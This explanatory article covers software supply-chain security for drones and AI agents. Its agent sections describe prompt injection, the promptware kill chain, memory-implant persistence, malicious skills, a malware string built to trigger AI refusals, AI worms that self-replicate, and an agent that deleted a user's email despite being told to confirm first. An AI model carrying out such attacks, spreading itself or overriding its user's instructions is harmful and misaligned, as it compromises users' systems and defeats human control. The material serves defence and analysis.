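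Press accounts of the Quantum Systems case place the attackers on the server that distributes updates. If they controlled only that server and the company kept its signing key elsewhere, they could not have produced a valid signature for a new file. They could have obtained one if they also controlled the build or signing system. No public account reports whether the QBase file had a valid signature. Its arrival on customers' servers does not show that it did, because a server can store and forward a file that the computers behind it would refuse to install.

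### Secure boot

Code signing, as described so far, protects the moment of installation. Secure boot repeats the check every time the machine starts.

The first program to run is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. This program checks the bootloader's signature before handing over control to it. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way, and some machines also check the applications. If a check fails, the machine stops or loads a clean recovery copy.

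Secure boot detects firmware that an attacker changed outside the update process, for example by opening the casing or exploiting a flaw in a running system. RayInitiator, the more persistent of the two Cisco firewall implants, is the kind of implant it is meant to prevent. Cisco reported finding altered start-up code only on older models that lacked secure boot.

Secure boot would also catch a forged file installed by a faulty update program, if the file replaced something in the chain. On an ordinary computer, the chain usually ends with the operating system. A mission-planning program starts later, so malware disguised as an update to it could run on a computer that had passed every check. If the maker's own systems signed the malicious code, the machine would accept it at installation and secure boot would accept it at every start.

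### Staged release

A maker can also release an update in stages to limit how many machines it reaches before anyone can see what it does. The update goes first to test machines, then to a small share of the fleet, and to the rest only after a waiting period without trouble. The maker watches for crashes, unusual network traffic and customer complaints, and halts the release if something looks wrong.

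This doesn't depend on where the file came from, so it can expose a malicious update with a perfectly valid signature. The chance of doing so depends on how visibly the malware behaves. Suppose that each infected machine has a probability p of showing a noticeable symptom during the waiting period, and that the first group has n machines that behave independently. The chance that at least one of them reveals the problem is

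1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 machines and p at one per cent, this comes to about 63 per cent. If the malware does nothing until the waiting period is over, p is zero and the size of the group makes no difference. Malware can also target particular machines. In 2019, the security company Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had sent a malicious update to owners of ASUS computers through ASUS's own servers, with a valid ASUS signature. The code targeted about 600 specific machines and did little on the others, so a small trial group would probably have shown no sign of the attack.

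An attacker inside the maker's network may also be able to skip the staged rollout and send the file to every customer at once. Customers can guard against this by holding updates on their own servers and testing them on a few machines first. The QBase file reportedly reached customers' servers but not the drones, which left a chance for someone to inspect it before it went further.

Delaying updates is risky because a genuine update often fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. A two-week delay leaves a fleet exposed for those two weeks, and a drone maker trying to keep up with an enemy's new jamming equipment may not be able to wait that long.

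### Remote attestation

Remote attestation, which Hallyburton and Pajic recommend for LiDAR sensors, could also let an army check which software each of its drones and ground stations has started.

Each machine needs a protected chip with its own private key and a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. As the machine starts, it takes the fingerprint of each program before running it and sends the fingerprint to the chip. The chip combines this with the current contents of the register, so that

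new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the program)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence, and malware that runs later cannot change it back to the value that clean software would have produced. The computer requesting the proof, called the verifier, then sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the register value together with that number, so the machine cannot replay an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved values. If the value is not on the list, the operator can keep the machine on the ground.

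Attestation would expose a forged file that a machine had installed, as long as the measurements cover the relevant program. It would also help establish how many recipients installed the file in the Quantum Systems case, which is still unclear. With a reliable record from each computer, the Bundeswehr might have been able to ground only the affected systems, or none.

Whether attestation would catch a malicious file released from inside the maker's systems depends on who keeps the list of approved versions. If the customer's verifier automatically approves every version the maker publishes, it will approve the malicious one too. If the customer adds a version only after announcing, inspecting and testing it, the verifier will flag any unplanned update. Staff at the customers' servers reportedly made a similar check by eye.

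Even then, attestation records what the machine loaded, usually at start-up. It may miss code that an attacker later injects into a running program.

### When the maker's own systems are compromised

An attacker who controls a maker's build system can get past code signing and secure boot, and has a fair chance of getting past the other two defences if the malware waits before acting. The maker therefore has to protect the steps before the software is signed.

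The maker can keep the private key in a separate device that never releases it and that signs only after two employees approve. This stops an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, but both employees may still approve a file that somebody altered before they saw it. To catch such a change, the maker can build the same source code on two separate computers and compare the resulting files. They should be identical, so any difference means that something on one of the computers has changed the program. An attacker would then have to compromise both computers in the same way or hide the malicious code in the source, where a reviewer could find it.

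Customers can ask for advance notice of each release, with its fingerprint, through a channel separate from the maker's update network. The notice would let them reject a file that the maker's staff didn't intend to send, even if it had a valid signature and arrived on the day of a scheduled release. It would not protect them if the attacker altered the program before the staff computed the fingerprint.

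## How malicious instructions and code get into AI agents

To send out a malicious update, an attacker has to write a program and get it past any checks the machines perform. But a sentence in an email can make an AI agent act against its owner. Code signing doesn't stop this because the attacker installs no new software.

### Prompt injection

The developer's rules, the user's request and any content the agent has fetched all reach the language model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their rules priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training works only most of the time, so the model may follow an instruction that appears in the text of a web page.

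The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model takes instructions and data through the same input. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SQL injection usually affects only the database, whereas prompt injection can reach everything the agent has permission to use.

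In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them where someone else's agent will read them, and one page containing them can affect every user whose agent opens it. Those users may never see the instructions, because the attacker can write them in the same colour as the background or hide them in an image or an audio recording.

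### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues call prompts that work like malware "promptware". In February 2026 they described its seven stages for general readers in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay on Schneier on Security. "Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence of steps in an attack, any of which a defender might interrupt.

Suppose a small museum has an AI agent that reads email, keeps the calendar, remembers the staff's preferences and can order catering. A prankster wants the museum to serve pineapple pizza at every meeting, so he emails the museum a brochure that contains a line addressed to AI agents. When the agent opens the brochure to summarise it, the line enters the model's input, a step called initial access.

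The museum's rules forbid the agent to order food without the manager's approval, so the prankster's brochure also has to get the model to act as if the rule doesn't apply. This is privilege escalation, which with language models usually means jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. On an ordinary computer, an intruder escalates by gaining new powers, such as an administrator's account. The museum's agent can already order food, so the prankster only has to get it to break the rule. If the museum let the agent order food without approval, he could skip this stage.

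Reconnaissance comes next, although in conventional attacks it comes before the break-in. The agent follows the brochure's instruction to work out what it has access to, and finds the catering account, the list of meetings and the address of a neighbouring museum's agent. The prankster didn't have to know about any of these in advance.

The attack persists because the agent saves a note in its memory that the staff like pineapple pizza and that the current menu is on a certain web page. The prankster controls that page, which gives him command and control, so he can change the agent's next order by changing pineapple to anchovies on the page.

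Lateral movement happens when the agent invites the neighbouring museum to a joint meeting and copies the note into the invitation, which the other museum's agent reads. In the last stage, action on objective, the pizza arrives and the museum pays for it. A criminal with the same access might have stolen the donor list instead.

Real attacks have involved fewer stages. "Invitation Is All You Need" demonstrated an attack that hid an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. This attack went through five stages but did not include reconnaissance or command and control.

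Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and none went through all seven stages. The most that any reached was five, which an experiment had already done in March 2024. The share reaching at least four stages rose from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. (The paper's abstract gives the total reaching at least four as 21, but its table adds up to 22.) The increase fits with companies giving agents more tools and memory. But the sample consists of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so it is poor evidence of how often criminals use these methods.

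The clearest financial loss in the collection occurred in November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. This was a special case because Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to persuade it.

Only two of the 36 attacks achieved command and control through prompts alone. In several others, the attacker got the agent to run code and then used ordinary malware for remote control. This helps defenders a little, because existing security software can detect ordinary malware.

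### An implant in the agent's memory

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the first, an instruction stays in an email or document and takes effect whenever a search brings that item into the model's input. For example, a poisoned email about parking has no effect until someone asks about parking. In the second, the instruction is stored in the agent's own long-term memory. This is more dependable for the attacker because the instruction can affect every later session.

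Agents need a separate memory because the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. When something seems worth keeping, the agent writes a short note to a file or database. At the start of each new session, the software around the model copies the saved notes into the model's input, often before the user has typed anything. The museum's note about pizza would appear among genuine notes about opening hours and the director's holidays. Unless the developer also stores each note's source, the model has no record that this one came from a stranger's brochure.

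The note is stored outside the model, so it survives a restart or a switch to a newer model, although the newer model may be less likely to follow it. A virus scanner that looks for malicious programs wouldn't flag the note, because it is only a sentence about lunch. Somebody has to read the memory and recognise that the line doesn't belong there, which is difficult if the attacker has made it plausible. Deleting the line may not be enough, because if the brochure is still in the mailbox, the agent may read it and save the note again.

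Researchers showed in September 2024 that a web page could plant a note in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak the user's data in later conversations. A month later, another demonstration planted a note that made ChatGPT keep fetching new commands from a page the attacker controlled. Another attack on ChatGPT's memory, from January 2026, suggests that the problem persisted.

An agent can ask the user before it saves anything to memory, although a busy user may approve a harmless-looking note. Developers can also erase the memory regularly, but Brodt and colleagues see a significant drawback, since the agent also loses its useful notes.

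### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a particular task. It contains written instructions and often scripts for the agent to run, so an attacker can use it to deliver malicious text, malicious code or both. Because users usually install skills on purpose, the attacker doesn't have to find a way to get the agent to read a document.

Skills became popular with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that came out in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. In early February 2026, *From Automation to Infection*, by the file-scanning service VirusTotal, reported that the service had found hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. They looked like helpful automation but delivered back doors, password stealers and other malware.

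The security company ESET (2026) has published a much larger count. From March to mid-May, it scanned nearly 800,000 skills and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. It flagged a further 25,000 as suspicious, according to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*. ESET sells security products, and it released the figures in the same announcement as a €40 million investment in AI security, which included new products for protecting agents.

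ESET's half-year threat report (2026) shows that the company uses "malicious" broadly. One blocked skill evaluated videos with Google's Gemini model and loaded the user's access key from a file. ESET objected that the skill's developers could later change the instructions and send themselves the key. Other blocked skills used break-in tools common to both criminals and professional security testers. A cautious company would have good reason to keep all of these off its computers, but the 3,000 blocked skills were not all attacks. ESET's figures also don't show how many people installed them.

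Between March and May, the number of skills ESET scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it blocked rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. ESET emphasises the growth, but the share of skills that were malicious fell from about one per cent to about a third of one per cent. That is still a high rate for software that may have access to its user's email and bank card.

### Poisoned software packages

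Programmers rarely write all their own code. They download packages, ready-made components that other people maintain, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In 2026, attackers repeatedly put malicious code into packages that AI developers use, and it reached victims the same way as a malicious update from a maker.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with prompt injection. Cline's developers used an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing a report. On 28 January an attacker filed one whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's official update. The update put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked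 for it. Krebs on Security (2026) attributes the details to the security firm grith.ai.

In March, a hacking group called TeamPCP attacked a series of programming tools. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a break-in on 19 March at Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM, which lets a program use language models from many companies, ran Trivy in its automated build. Willison (2026) thinks the attackers probably used the compromised Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched computers for database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets.

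The attackers in this campaign also stole keys to cloud services and AI models, according to the security company CloudSEK, cited in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. A registry can remove a malicious package within minutes, but thieves can use copied keys for weeks or months if the owners don't replace them. Some thieves resell access to AI models. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found companies that had lost millions of dollars this way before they noticed.

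*AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor also holds biometric data that it uses to verify its experts' identities. CAIS places the theft in a wave of attacks on AI software that also left back doors on developers' computers, but does not say which tool let the hackers into Mercor. The hacking group TeamPCP was not necessarily behind all of these attacks. Google linked one of the largest to North Korea, and in August Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages, as Udinmwen reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026).

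In May, TeamPCP was linked to malicious packages from the French AI company Mistral AI, from Guardrails AI and from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malware stole credentials for cloud services, AI tools and messaging apps. It could also attach itself to the programming tools Claude Code and Visual Studio Code and run again each time the developer opened them. A separate program watched for new GitHub tokens, which let software use an account, and stole those too. A developer who deleted the package and replaced the stolen tokens but missed these additions could have the new tokens stolen as well.

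The malicious TanStack packages also carried valid provenance records, which certify where and how a package was built. The records were accurate because the attackers had hijacked TanStack's real release process.

SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes a later variant, Hades, which starts with a message asking defenders' AI tools for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers who found it think the attackers wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop analysing the file. The trick does not work on conventional scanners because they do not interpret the text as a request.

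In October, an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, this time through its developers' agents. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when the developers accidentally published a master key to the platform that runs their agents. They quickly removed the key from public view but forgot to cancel it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that let the agents propose changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of the developers' GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted it, so it gave the attacker control of all their code.

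The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week the developers had relaxed the rule to release more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it. The new version stole credentials and installed a back door. Arghire reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attacker also published this version through Docker, a system for distributing ready-to-run software.

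### Keeping trusted and untrusted text apart

Schneier and his co-authors argue that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, and that defenders should assume some malicious text will get in. Brodt and colleagues used expert judgement rather than tests to rate 21 kinds of defence by the stage of attack they address and what they cost. They judged that only three can prevent an attack at some stage, one of them only under strict settings. The rest reduce the risk or limit the damage.

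Filters that search incoming text for hidden instructions are easy to add and hardly inconvenience the user, but developers have to keep updating them as attackers find new wordings. A stronger method is to have the agent write its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. If the museum's manager asks for a summary of the brochure, the plan contains no food order, and the brochure can't add one, though it might still distort the summary. Researchers have also got around this defence with instructions that take effect in a later turn of the conversation, when the agent makes a new plan.

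Developers can also give untrusted text to a different model from the one that takes the user's instructions. Brodt and colleagues count this among the three preventive defences, but give it their worst rating for both usability and the effort of building it. An agent that can't act freely on what it reads is also less useful, because people want it to do things like read an email about a changed flight and rebook the hotel.

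### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions work even when the model has been fooled. Willison warns against giving an agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick such an agent into leaking the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not other harm, such as deleting files.

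The October attack on LiteLLM shows the danger of giving agents broad permissions. If the agents' token had only allowed them to propose changes, the attacker would probably have needed another way to take over the release process. Many individual users also give agents too much access. James Wilson of the security programme Risky Business told Krebs on Security that too many people run OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it from their other files and accounts.

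### Human approval

An approval rule has to be built into software that the model cannot override. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. No attacker was involved. Her rule was only text in the model's input. A program that blocked every deletion until she pressed a button would have enforced it.

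Even an enforced rule depends on the person who approves requests. Someone who sees fifty a day will probably stop reading them, and an attacker can make a request look routine. The LiteLLM attacker didn't have to deceive anyone, because the system accepted a stolen token as an engineer's approval. The stricter rule, with its device in the office, would have been harder to defeat, although an attacker with the owner's rights might have been able to switch it off.

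### Vetted add-ons

Companies can restrict their agents to skills and packages that someone has reviewed, but a single check is not enough. ESET found a skill that could rewrite its own instructions, so an agent might later run different instructions from the ones a reviewer approved. Provenance records wouldn't have exposed the malicious TanStack packages either.

Waiting a while before installing new versions, as drone owners can do with updates, also helps against poisoned packages. In October, an outside researcher reported the malicious LiteLLM release within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it about an hour and 45 minutes after it appeared. A company that waited a day before installing new releases from PyPI would have avoided it.

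## Why repeated attempts are hard to defeat

A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker against one target. An intruder who fails can usually try again, so a defence that stops almost every attempt may still fail if there are enough of them. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

### The chance of at least one success

Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that all n of them fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one is

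1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula gave the chance that a trial group of machines would expose a malicious update.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one per cent, the defence stops 99 attempts in 100, but the attacker still has a slightly better than even chance of getting in within 69 attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 100. When p is small, the number of attempts needed for even odds is roughly 0.69 divided by p. Halving p to half a per cent therefore only doubles the number, to 139. That may deter an attacker who must put a lot of money or effort into each attempt, but it hardly matters to one who can automate them.

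The formula fits best when each attempt is new, such as an email to a different employee or a prompt injection in new wording, and when neither side learns from the failures. It fits badly when the attacker repeats something that cannot work, such as trying the same wrong key in a lock, because the extra attempts do not raise the chance of success.

### Layers that fail together

Defenders often put several barriers in a row. Suppose there are three, and each lets through 10 per cent of the attempts that reach it. If they fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. To have a better than even chance of getting through, an attacker would need seven attempts against one such barrier and 693 against all three. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts against all three still has a 63 per cent chance of success.

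Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if getting past one barrier doesn't make the next one easier. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a single flaw opens all three, perhaps because the same administrator's password works on each, and that the attacker finds any such flaw at once. The chance of success on the first attempt becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 per cent, which is 51 times as high as before. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.0 per cent. The defender would do much better to give each barrier its own password.

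The shared flaw matters most when an attacker gets only a few tries. After 1,000 attempts, it raises the chance of a break-in only from 63 to 65 per cent, because by then repeated attempts alone account for most of the risk.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they have different suppliers, credentials and operators. Unitree's robots, which all used one key, are an extreme example of the opposite. The 5 per cent in this calculation is invented, and a real defender would rarely know the true figure.

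### Where the defender does better

The basic formula also assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the targets are immune to the attack and the other half fall to 2 per cent of attempts. The average is still one per cent. But if the attacker picks a target at random and makes 100 attempts against it, the chance of success is

½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent instead of 63. No number of further attempts can raise it above 50 per cent, because half the time the attacker has chosen a target that will never fall.

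This assumption is realistic when success depends on something fixed, such as whether a robot checks the signature on its firmware. A fixed condition like this helps the defender of one particular machine, but it doesn't stop an attacker who will settle for any machine and picks a new one at random for each attempt. That attacker's chance of success after 100 attempts is again 63 per cent.

Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose that the defender notices each failure with probability d and that noticing one ends the campaign. Let W be the attacker's chance of eventually winning, with no limit on the number of attempts. The attacker either succeeds on the first attempt or fails, goes unnoticed and is back at the start, so

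W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W

Solving for W gives

W = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of being detected (d), the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding (W) is about 9 per cent. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. The defender can gain a large advantage without noticing most failures, because the attacker expects to fail many times before succeeding.

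| Situation | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier that lets 1% through | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Three independent layers that each let 10% through | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| The same layers with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5.1% | 5.9% | 14% | 65% |
| One target, with an even chance of being immune or falling at 2% | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
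| One barrier that lets 1% through, with a 10% chance of noticing each failure | 1% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The detection formula holds only if somebody acts on the alert and can shut the attacker out, for example by cancelling a stolen account. Automated detection may raise d, but it won't help if nobody follows up the alerts. An attacker who can return from a new address has lost only one campaign, and eight campaigns, each with a 9 per cent chance of success, give a 54 per cent chance of at least one success.

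Attackers can also make their failed attempts where the defender won't see them. Someone who buys the same model of robot can experiment on it at home for months and use only the finished attack on the target.

Defenders can lower p by finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers do. Over two weeks, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used several AI models to look for set-up mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

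### The price of an attempt

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who never gets caught needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. When p is one per cent and each attempt takes £1,000 of skilled labour, a success costs £100,000 on average, which rules out most targets. At £10 per attempt, the average falls to £1,000, and many small companies become worth attacking.

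AI could lower c by doing the work of a skilled intruder, and better models could also raise p. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026, mostly on networks that nobody was defending.

### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the goal as copying sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the attacker has to steal credentials and move between computers.

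In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three of ten. The newer Mythos also completed three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before.

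If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of independent runs, two runs give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, and five give 83 per cent. At a 60 per cent success rate, two runs give 84 per cent. But ten runs are too few to measure these rates well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the increase from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

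An attacker with more computing power can make longer attempts, and more of them. Mythos was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with a higher limit.

The price of a run is less certain. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a second-hand summary of AISI's research, puts the figure at about £65 for Opus 4.6. At that rate, 100 runs would cost £6,500, but Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, and Mythos may cost more.

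AISI's networks are much easier to attack than a well-run company's. They are small, and the model starts with access to the network. There are no active defenders, and setting off an alert has no consequences, so d is effectively zero. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

Detection could make a large difference, because a 32-step attack gives the defender 32 chances to notice it. If the defender had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, only about 19 per cent of complete attacks would go unnoticed. A model that finished 30 per cent of its runs on an undefended network would then finish about 6 per cent undetected.

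*The Offensive Frontier*, a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, comes somewhat closer to real conditions. Booz Allen had each model attack a network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, and scored its progress from network records and intrusion sensors. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, this network was defended, and only Mythos reached the end. But a sensor that records an intrusion doesn't necessarily stop it, and Booz Allen sells cyber defence.

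Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a simulation as a forecast, but attackers may still have gained something, since many small break-ins wouldn't look like a catastrophe.

AISI's shorter tests suggest that p is rising for harder tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimate is rough for such capable models because only six of AISI's tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

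### A worm that plans its own attacks

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, always broke in the same way, so a computer with the right patch was safe from it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it finds.

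The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, based the worm on a freely available language model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor. When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable processor, it can run the model there. The attacker then pays nothing for further attempts, and no AI company can stop the attempts by closing an account.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These included Linux and Windows computers and simple connected devices, and each had at least one weakness of a kind that is common in companies. The worm ran for seven days each time without human help. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper describes 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but it is 70 per cent of 33.)

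Individual attempts often failed. In 954 attempts, the worm identified the right weakness 785 times and gained administrator control 346 times, which is 36 per cent of all attempts and 44 per cent of those in which it had identified the weakness. Faulty attack code caused about two-thirds of the failures that occurred after the worm had identified the weakness.

After a failure of this kind, it is worth trying again because the next version of the code may work. When one copy of the worm stopped attacking a machine, another could return later and plan a new attack. Guan and colleagues say these retries let an unreliable worm spread so far. But the spread slowed as the easier machines ran out, and about ten were still uncompromised after a week. This is closer to the model with unequal targets than to the basic formula.

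The researchers also included three weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the language model's training ended. The worm could look up public information about them, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A patch protects a machine only after the owner installs it, so a worm that can use a new weakness within days leaves owners less time to install the patch.

The conditions favoured the worm. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers wrote tools for copying the worm because the language model made too many mistakes when it tried to install itself unaided. In the main experiment, the model also ran on the researchers' own processors. In a separate test, the worm tried 32 times to set up the model on a machine it had taken over, and succeeded in 69 per cent of those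 attempts.

The experiment didn't test detection, but its results allow a rough estimate of what detection might achieve. The worm failed about 40 times in each run. If defenders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each failure, the worm would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of going unnoticed for the whole week. But at its average success rate, it would have taken control of five or six machines before the first alert.

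An alert might not end the campaign, because surviving copies can reinfect a machine after someone has cleaned it. Defenders would at least have time to respond, because the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, while older worms spread in minutes or hours. Segmenting the network would have slowed the worm further.

David Lie, a Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*. The researchers released the paper while it was still under peer review. They withheld the worm's code and many details for safety, which also makes the results harder for others to check.

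A separate experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on one team's worm. Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* describes agents that broke into vulnerable computers and installed a working copy of a language model on them. Qwen3.5-122B, a freely available Chinese model, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, although it was installing a copy of Qwen rather than itself. An attacker with a 6 per cent success rate needs 12 independent attempts for better than even odds of succeeding at least once, while one with a 33 per cent rate needs only two.

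### Small models on household devices

The Toronto worm needs at least one expensive processor. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes experiments that tested separate parts of such a worm.

To test whether the devices had enough computing power, the researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and split the model Gemma4-26B-A4B among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

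The researchers then tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small developer boards to servers.

In the last experiment, an agent had to spread through a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other freely available model could complete the sequence without its help. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. The devices had no password, so the agent didn't have to break through any protection.

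Anthropic has not shown a small model spreading by itself from one household device to another. The models that might fit on these devices couldn't manage the spread, and the one that could was too big.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better over several tries than one whose chance of success stays the same. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that copies of a model did better when they inherited notes from earlier attempts. Птушкина identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and says it succeeded in setting itself up 45 per cent of the time at first and 61 to 84 per cent of the time with notes. If every attempt had a 45 per cent chance, two attempts would give a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. If the notes raise the second attempt's chance to 61 per cent, the total is 79 per cent. These figures are for installing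 the model, though, not for breaking into a device.

The attempts would be very slow. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on the TV boxes, and the larger Gemma model 71 to 150 hours. Even at 28 hours each, a copy could make only six attempts a week. By comparison, ordinary malware can start running within seconds on a device it was written for.

A worm that carries a language model would also be easier to notice. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that it would send several gigabytes to each newly infected device and create unusual traffic between devices. The worm could spread more slowly to attract less attention, but would then make fewer attempts.

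Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to spread this way by the end of 2026. It bases this on past improvements in general AI ability, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily run faster on a TV box. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected such a model around the summer of 2027.

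Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. He told Engadget that the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial. He thinks AI will change the economics of attack and defence by taking over work that people now do, such as adapting malware to a new kind of device. That would lower c even if no model ever spread by itself.

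In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. He thinks the greater threat now comes from people who use AI to improve their attacks.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the promptware essay, told Scripps News that owners have no way to patch many household devices and can only throw them away. On such a device, p won't fall while the owner keeps it, so even a slow worm has time for many attempts.

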